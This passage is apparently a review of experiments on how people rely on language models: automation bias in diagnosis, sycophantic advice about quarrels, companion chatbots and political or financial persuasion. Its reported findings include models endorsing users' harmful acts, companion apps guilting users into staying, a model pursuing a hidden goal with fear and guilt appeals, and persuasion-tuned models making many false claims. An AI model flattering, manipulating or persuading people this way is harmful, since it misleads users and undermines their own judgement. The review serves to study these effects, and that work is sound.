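Stated uncertainty worked better in a trial with a newer model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged from the judgements of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the uncertainty range is 1.4 to 13.9 points.

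The traffic light requires three more models to check every answer, and the study's design can't separate the light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure. Other models may also easily spot errors that researchers insert into one model's output. But when several models make the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong answer, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it would have less reason to look further.

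Making people answer before they see the AI's answer is supposed to stop them from staying too close to it, which is known as anchoring. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it brought no benefit. Overall scores didn't differ significantly between clinicians who answered first and those who saw the AI's analysis first, and the second group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding participants who didn't follow the instructions.

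Having the clinician go first also affected the AI. Although the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Protecting the clinician's independence seems to have made the AI less independent, so a second opinion that agrees with the doctor may partly repeat what the doctor told the AI.

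Rewards and feedback have the clearest effect on how people treat wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which always combined the two, they doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues used money without feedback and found a smaller benefit. Among people shown the AI's answer, the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%, still only about half the share people got right on their own. Feedback is the hardest remedy to provide outside a laboratory, because telling people immediately whether they are right requires someone who already knows the answer, and that person would hardly need the AI. It is more practical in training that uses old cases with known outcomes.

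### Whether following a usually correct AI is rational

Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender isn't always irrational. A user who is much less accurate than an AI, and can't tell which of its answers are wrong, does best to follow them all. An experimenter who looked only at the questions the AI got wrong would then find that this user had surrendered completely.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a chatbot improved people's accuracy overall, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. People were correct 71.0% of the time when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people responded to right and wrong answers in the same way whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, they would break even with a chatbot that was right about 36% of the time and gain about 23 percentage points with one that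 was right 95% of the time.

They probably wouldn't react the same way, however. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, people who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one, and they may follow a larger share of the errors that remain. They could still end up with fewer wrong answers. Someone who consults an AI that is wrong half the time and follows 80% of its errors accepts 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, even a person who never questions it accepts only two. The rate at which people follow planted errors is therefore a poor measure of how much harm an accurate system does.

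Planted errors are better evidence about whether people could have noticed a mistake. Rewards and feedback made people reject twice as many wrong answers, which suggests they could have caught many of the errors they had accepted. This counts against the view that everyone in the ordinary condition was sensibly deferring to a better judge. It also makes planted errors a fair way to compare remedies, as long as researchers check that people don't start rejecting good advice as well.

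Researchers choose mistakes that a careful person can detect, such as the intuitive answer to a puzzle or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms, but a strong model may fail mainly on questions that its users can't answer either. Users who follow it on those questions are not overrelying on it in the strict sense, because they could not have done better alone, though they might have done better by asking someone else or admitting that they didn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with an AI that is usually right. If they did, most of the answers they gave instead would be correct, and the few wrong ones would be hard to tell from the rest.

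## Experiments on flattery, personal advice and companionship

Researchers have no correct answer against which to check advice about a quarrel, so they compare people who got flattering advice with people who got other advice or none. Their findings depend heavily on which comparison they choose.

### Siding with people who were in the wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how often AI models approve of users' actions. They sent 11,587 messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Another language model picked out the replies that gave a clear verdict on the user's action. The endorsement rate is the share of those verdicts that were favourable.

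On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers had an endorsement rate of 39%, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models' average endorsement rate was 47%. The other 2,000 messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

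The paper sums this up as AI affirming users 49% more often than people do. That figure seems to be an average of percentage-point gaps, because a rate can't be 51% higher than zero except in percentage points. The rates for general requests and harmful statements also leave out replies without a clear verdict, which were the majority. A typical model gave a verdict on only 1,432 of the harmful statements, so an endorsement rate of 47% means it approved of about one statement in ten.

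Reddit's verdicts may not be a fair standard because they reflect the norms of one online community, although the researchers got similar results with paid crowdworkers as judges. The voters read the same one-sided accounts as the models, so the missing side of the story doesn't explain why their verdicts differed. Sometimes the voters plainly had the better answer. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

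In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared top-voted Reddit replies with answers from language models. They ranked the models' answers higher overall, and also for effectiveness and warmth. This doesn't rule out that the models were too lenient about who was to blame, since advice can have that fault and still be useful and kind.

A bigger limitation is that the forum had blamed all 2,000 authors, so a model that answered at random would have sided with about half of them. The gap on general requests is better evidence that models lean towards the user. The most direct test would be to give a model each person's version of the same dispute, in separate conversations, and see whether it agreed with both.

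### Willingness to repair a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute for which Reddit users had blamed them, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with those users. In the other, participants talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives, and the chatbot was instructed to either approve or disapprove of their actions. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

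| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after flattery | Willingness to repair the quarrel, after flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the October preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported only the first and last of these experiments, with the same percentages. They gave the gap between models and people as 50% instead of 49%.

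The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. On a seven-point scale, flattery added about one point to people's belief that they were right and took half a point off their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The flattered group's average willingness was still about 4.4, above the scale's midpoint.

Participants stated these intentions straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The closest evidence of behaviour comes from letters that participants wrote to the other person. Three quarters of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with half of those who had received flattering ones. An apology isn't always the right outcome, since some participants in the live chats may not have been at fault.

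The comparison group matters more, because Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that compared flattering replies about conflicts with neutral ones. After one conversation, the flattered group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the experiment measured blame and perspective-taking, not apologies. But it suggests that an assistant's failure to challenge people may affect them more than its praise does.

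### Trusting the flatterer

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than the critical one's. They trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw their adviser as more objective.

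Other experiments also suggest that people have trouble recognising flattery. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a preprint by Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed topics such as gun control with a chatbot that agreed with them, challenged them or had no special instructions. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026) reports that participants saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. The agreeing chatbot also raised people's opinion of themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with more or less flattering chatbots. Most didn't notice how the flattery affected the answers and attributed the differences to the task or to how they had phrased their questions, although many could describe overly agreeable chatbots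 they had used elsewhere.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied compliments and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. Agreement without compliments increased trust, while people's attitudes to the topic, self-driving cars, hardly changed. An assistant that stops praising users lavishly but keeps agreeing with them could therefore be harder to distrust.

### When flattering advice still improves decisions

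If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already lean, people who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 decisions from economics and related fields, such as how to invest, how much money to share with someone else and how to update an estimate. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI before deciding, and others decided without one.

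The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. Instructing the chatbot to be more flattering reduced this convergence, but still didn't leave people further apart than they were without AI.

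Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some bias, allow for it, and still learn from the chatbot. On questions with a right answer, the chatbot improved users' accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which is consistent with experience teaching people to discount flattery. On matters of taste or morality, though, convergence isn't necessarily an improvement, because the AI might be pulling everyone towards its own view.

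This is good evidence that flattering advice doesn't generally make people more extreme, but it is weaker evidence about advice on quarrels. An investor can learn something new about risk from a chatbot. When someone asks about a quarrel with a colleague, the chatbot's only information about the colleague is what the user has typed, so it has little to offset the flattery.

### Following personal advice

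The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested whether people act on an AI's advice about their lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most talked about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

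In the hobby group, 59.5% also said yes, which shows how readily people say yes to this question. Discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby raised the rate by 16 percentage points, based on people's own reports. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, more than 60% of the time. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But reliance is only miscalibrated if the advice is bad, and most of this advice was sound. Reviewers judged 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter had replaced these before participants saw them. There is also some evidence that people are selective. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted an AI's moral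 advice when it came with poor reasons.

The advice did not make people measurably happier than a chat about hobbies did. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so the reason may only be that people who are ready to make changes tend to feel better.

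The hobby group also makes it easier to avoid wrongly blaming the advice for harm. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or got clearly worse, but the rates were similar in every group. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that brief conversations with an AI on emotional topics improved how people felt at that moment. Lasting changes are harder to produce. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), participants logged their meals every day for seven weeks and messaged a nutrition chatbot at least five times a week. The features that used a language model had little or no effect on their diet, emotional well-being or use of the chatbot. The trial took place in mid-2024, and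 a current model might do better, but the quality of the advice is only part of why it is hard to change what people eat.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Single conversations can't show whether people come to depend on an assistant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

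Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly over the month. The study had no group that didn't use AI, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. The differences between the assigned groups were also small. People with a voice chatbot were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on a five-point scale. People assigned to personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those with a free choice, but less emotionally dependent.

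Even the apparent advantage of voice is doubtful, because the calculation adjusts for how long people talked. Voice users talked for longer, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes, so the adjustment leaves out of the estimate one way a voice chatbot could do harm.

Press reports of this trial often focused on its heaviest users, who ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than others, even after allowing for differences at the start. But nobody was assigned to heavy use, and people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more, so the result doesn't show that heavy use made them lonelier.

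### AI that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They found a pattern in the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship, which includes expressing emotions, claiming to have lived experience and showing a personal interest in the user. They could then add any amount of it:

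New activity = original activity + λ × pattern

At λ = 1 the model was warm and confiding, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, about λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28.

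Users became more attached even as their enjoyment faded. Those with the warm versions reported six points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness rose over the month. Their interest in having an AI companion in future also rose by about six points. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. They found this combination in 23% of participants, and estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

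"Addiction" would overstate what the trial measured. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and someone could be counted in the 23% by becoming a little sadder about that and a little more bored. The trial found no harm or benefit to health from the warm versions. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.05 to 0.05. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made no difference to health either.

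The topic of conversation had a small effect. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people assigned to discuss politics. The personal-conversation group was no worse off than a separate group that had talked to the chatbot only once, so its members may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. The people who discussed politics, like Luettgau and colleagues' hobby group, did at least as well as those who discussed their problems.

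### Goodbyes

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues offered participants extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% took it. A company that earns money from people's attention could take advantage of these goodbyes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes. About four in ten replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

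De Freitas and colleagues then tried these tactics on 3,300 US adults and found that they increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The baseline was low because most people who say goodbye then leave, and the increase includes replies from people who wrote back to complain. The result doesn't show that the tactics create lasting attachment, and some of them made people more inclined to abandon the app. But using guilt to keep someone in a conversation they had decided to end is clearly manipulation, even if they stay only a few minutes longer.

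### Flattery and other relationships

Flattery could also change how people feel about their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks in early 2026. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group used no AI. The conversations covered topics where approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

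The flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. The researchers attribute part of the drop in satisfaction to participants comparing the people around them with the chatbot, which made them feel nearly as well understood.

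Most of what the researchers expected to change did not. The flattered and neutral groups did not differ in how much time they spent with other people, how well understood they felt by them, how humble they were about their own opinions, or their mood. It is unclear whether flattery lowered social satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it, because participants were asked about it during the three weeks and the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys. The effect, a fifth of a point, is small. It could matter if it kept growing, but three weeks is too short to tell whether it would.

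### Reducing flattery without losing users

Some simple remedies for flattery don't work. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery was just as influential in a machine-like tone as in a warm one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but not its effect on them.

Letting users choose a chatbot doesn't protect them much from flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to keep using the flattering one. This group said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not that its advice was more useful.

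Changing the model itself is more promising, but it has drawbacks. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot by running each answer through the model a second time to remove approving language. After one conversation, people rated its practical advice about as highly as the flattering chatbot's, but felt less cared for. Over three weeks, they also found it less helpful and were less inclined to act on its advice, which is a problem when the advice is good.

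Developers don't seem to be under pressure to add more flattery. Users found Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their study to 102 other models and found no trend towards more flattery over time. Together with Ibrahim and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get, though the two studies involved very different decisions.

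People's preferences may also change with use. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings taken after one conversation would have overestimated the long-term appeal of warmth almost threefold. The appeal of flattery may not fade in the same way, since Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt better understood by the flattering chatbot as the weeks went on. A developer would have to keep surveying users for at least several weeks to learn what they lose when an assistant stops flattering them.

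## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

Some experiments test whether a model can move people towards a position someone else has chosen, rather than flatter the views they already hold. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the broadest test of manipulation so far in March 2026, with nine experiments involving 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

### A model with a hidden goal

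Participants made one of three kinds of decision. Some considered a public policy, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and gave their view again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of learning more:

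- Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards one option using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- Some talked to the same model with the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions also told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- The rest read a set of cards that favoured one option, and used no AI.

People who already leaned the chosen way had their view counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who leaned the other way counted as having changed sides if they crossed the midpoint. Participants could then sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also give up bonus money to donate to a campaign group, back their investment plan or try the supplement.

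Another model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they included only the goal. These percentages are approximate because this model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

The results below are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards. The odds are the number of people who showed the outcome divided by the number who didn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In each pair, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model given only the goal. Bold figures mark a significant difference from the cards.

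| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| Changed sides | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

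The two versions of the model differed significantly in only three of these 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health, and in all three the model told to manipulate had the larger effect. In the policy conversations, explicit instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but people changed their minds about equally often with either version.

People seemed easiest to influence in finance, partly because the finance cards had so little effect. Among people whose beliefs could be strengthened, the cards strengthened the beliefs of 17%, compared with 49% for the model told to manipulate. In health, the figures were 58% for the cards and 59% for the model.

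The model given only a goal strengthened the beliefs of 50% of participants, a smaller share than the health cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards were unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model repetitive and poorly informed about health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

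The design can't show how much of the model's influence came from manipulation. No group talked to a model that argued openly for one side or helped people decide for themselves. A conversation may simply hold people's attention better than a set of cards does.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in five of 12. Indian participants were less likely to become more convinced about policies and supplements, but more likely to sign, ask for advice or give up money. These comparisons combine all three groups, including people who only read cards, so they show that people in different countries respond differently to such a study, but not that AI manipulates Indians more effectively.

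People were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, for example, so the appeal may not be what made the persuasion fail.

Akbulut and colleagues also repeated the policy conversations with simulated users. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies with explicit instructions and 22.3% without them, more than twice the rates with real people. Tests that use only simulated users could therefore give a misleading estimate of how often a model manipulates real people.

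### Political persuasion with facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, and they mostly measure persuasion in general rather than manipulation specifically. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a given position. On average across conditions, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to that position on a 100-point scale than people who had no persuasive conversation. Among those who initially disagreed, the average difference was 15.2 points.

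Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Among participants contacted again a month after talking to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The researchers tested which strategies made the models more persuasive. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

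The models also made more mistakes when they made more claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points. In those settings, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

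The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to make up information led it to say more false things but didn't make it more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many claims may run out of good ones. Listeners can still believe the false claims, whether or not those claims changed their minds about the policy.

Training for persuasion worked even on a small model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change a listener's mind, then sent the listener that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company's safeguards on its largest models therefore can't prevent persuasion by people who train their own models.

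In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots moved people two to three points towards their candidate on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies than the candidates' personalities.

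Scientific American reports stronger results among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The effect exceeded ten points in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters have probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, so a few new facts could change their views more.

Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But despite this instruction, in every country the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates.

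### Newer models, expert rivals and real petitions

More recent experiments compare newer models with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. Across the studies, their rivals included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

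| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching, in which debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, didn't significantly improve their results. The gap between them and the AI disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say, which fits the earlier findings about dense factual claims. That advantage may not carry over to spoken conversation, where people can't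 take in 294 words at once.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people to act, rather than only change their opinions. The action was signing real petitions in the UK, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, a conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

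The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The comparison involved few conditions, with fairly similar effects on signing, so it could have missed a modest link between opinion and action. Even so, it is a good reason not to assume that a change in opinion will bring an equally large change in behaviour.

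Experiments that measured donations had mixed results. In the petition study, people gave about eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The canvassers had to persuade people by text, which may not be how they work best.

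### How much personal tailoring adds

Using personal data to tailor arguments to each individual, a common worry about AI, added only 0.43 points on average in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and no method added more than one point. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for holding it. Others also learned from details such as age, gender and party, or used them to select replies.

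*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that short advertisements and political appeals written by ChatGPT were more persuasive when they suited the reader's personality, politics or moral values than when they didn't. But the experiments mostly measured people's reactions to single messages, such as how convincing they found them, and someone can find an advertisement convincing without changing their mind.

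*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) measured attitudes on controversial issues and found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages did have a clear advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study.

Personal data may make a chatbot little more persuasive because its replies already respond to what the person says. Someone who objects to a policy because of its cost will get an answer about cost, whether or not the model has been given their age. The experiments also used fairly ordinary personal information. None tested a chatbot with access to months of someone's private worries, which would give it much more information about which fears to exploit.

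### Opinions in a suggested sentence

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had suggestions for continuing their sentences from an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side.

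People with an opinionated assistant were more likely to argue its side in their posts and to agree with it in a survey afterwards, when it was no longer making suggestions. Most didn't notice that it was biased. They may have argued its side in the posts because accepting a suggestion is easier than writing a sentence. The survey answers are harder to explain that way, and suggest that people can come to adopt an opinion by helping to write it.

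In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 2,582 people. The AI's suggestions changed attitudes more when they appeared during writing than when people read similar points as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't measurably reduce the effect.

This kind of influence resembles the office worker's situation more than a political debate does. When her assistant drafts a message to her colleague, it gives an account of the quarrel in her voice. However, neither experiment followed people for long, and writing about a general issue may differ from writing about one's own life.

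### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 claims made by the model and rated 127 true and one misleading.

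A 20% fall takes someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so many participants still leaned towards their theory. But researchers had often assumed that such beliefs meet psychological needs and hardly respond to evidence. A chatbot can immediately answer obscure claims that few friends or relatives could, such as one about the melting point of steel.

A later study, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version's safeguards did little to prevent this. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A further conversation that corrected the false claims also reversed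 the increase in belief. Debunking therefore seems to have some advantage over promoting conspiracy theories, but only when the model keeps to accurate information.

### When persuasion by facts is manipulation

The conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs come close to rational persuasion, because nearly all the claims in them were true. Conversations are harder to classify when the model's purpose is hidden or when almost a third of its claims are wrong.

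Inaccurate claims misrepresent their subject, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as one mark of manipulation. Not every account counts an honest mistake as manipulation, but these mistakes came from systems instructed or trained to persuade. A model that selects each reply for its predicted effect on the listener, with no reward for accuracy, is close to what Klenk calls careless influence. The same objection applies to its true claims, because it would have made different ones if those had been more persuasive.

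David Rand, who co-wrote both 2025 political studies, told AIhub in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". People expect a campaigner to leave out the other side's best points, so one-sidedness is less deceptive when it is obvious. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This makes the experiment closer to an open debate, and it shows that people can be persuaded even when they know the AI is trying to do so.

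Akbulut and colleagues' participants had no such notice. In the finance experiments, they believed they were trying out an investment platform. They rated the model with only a hidden goal 3.8 out of 5 for prioritizing helping them make the best decision for themselves, although it had been instructed to push one of the funds. People who believe an adviser is impartial have less reason to look for what it has left out. This influence is hidden even if every sentence is true. Susser and colleagues' definition also requires that it exploit a weakness, and whether it does is more debatable.

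The number of claims is also a problem. Someone who receives 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation gets one about every 25 seconds, which is too fast to check them. Few people would call a lawyer's brief manipulative for being dense with facts, but its reader can take a week over it and hear from the other side.

If such persuasion is manipulative because its purpose is hidden, disclosing that purpose should help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning given to some people before they talked to a persuasive model. In one study, a further group learned about that model's particular motives. The paper reports a protective effect, whereas warnings about writing assistants failed. People can prepare to question an argument, but they may not think to question a suggested ending to their own sentence.

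### Paid volunteers and invented stakes

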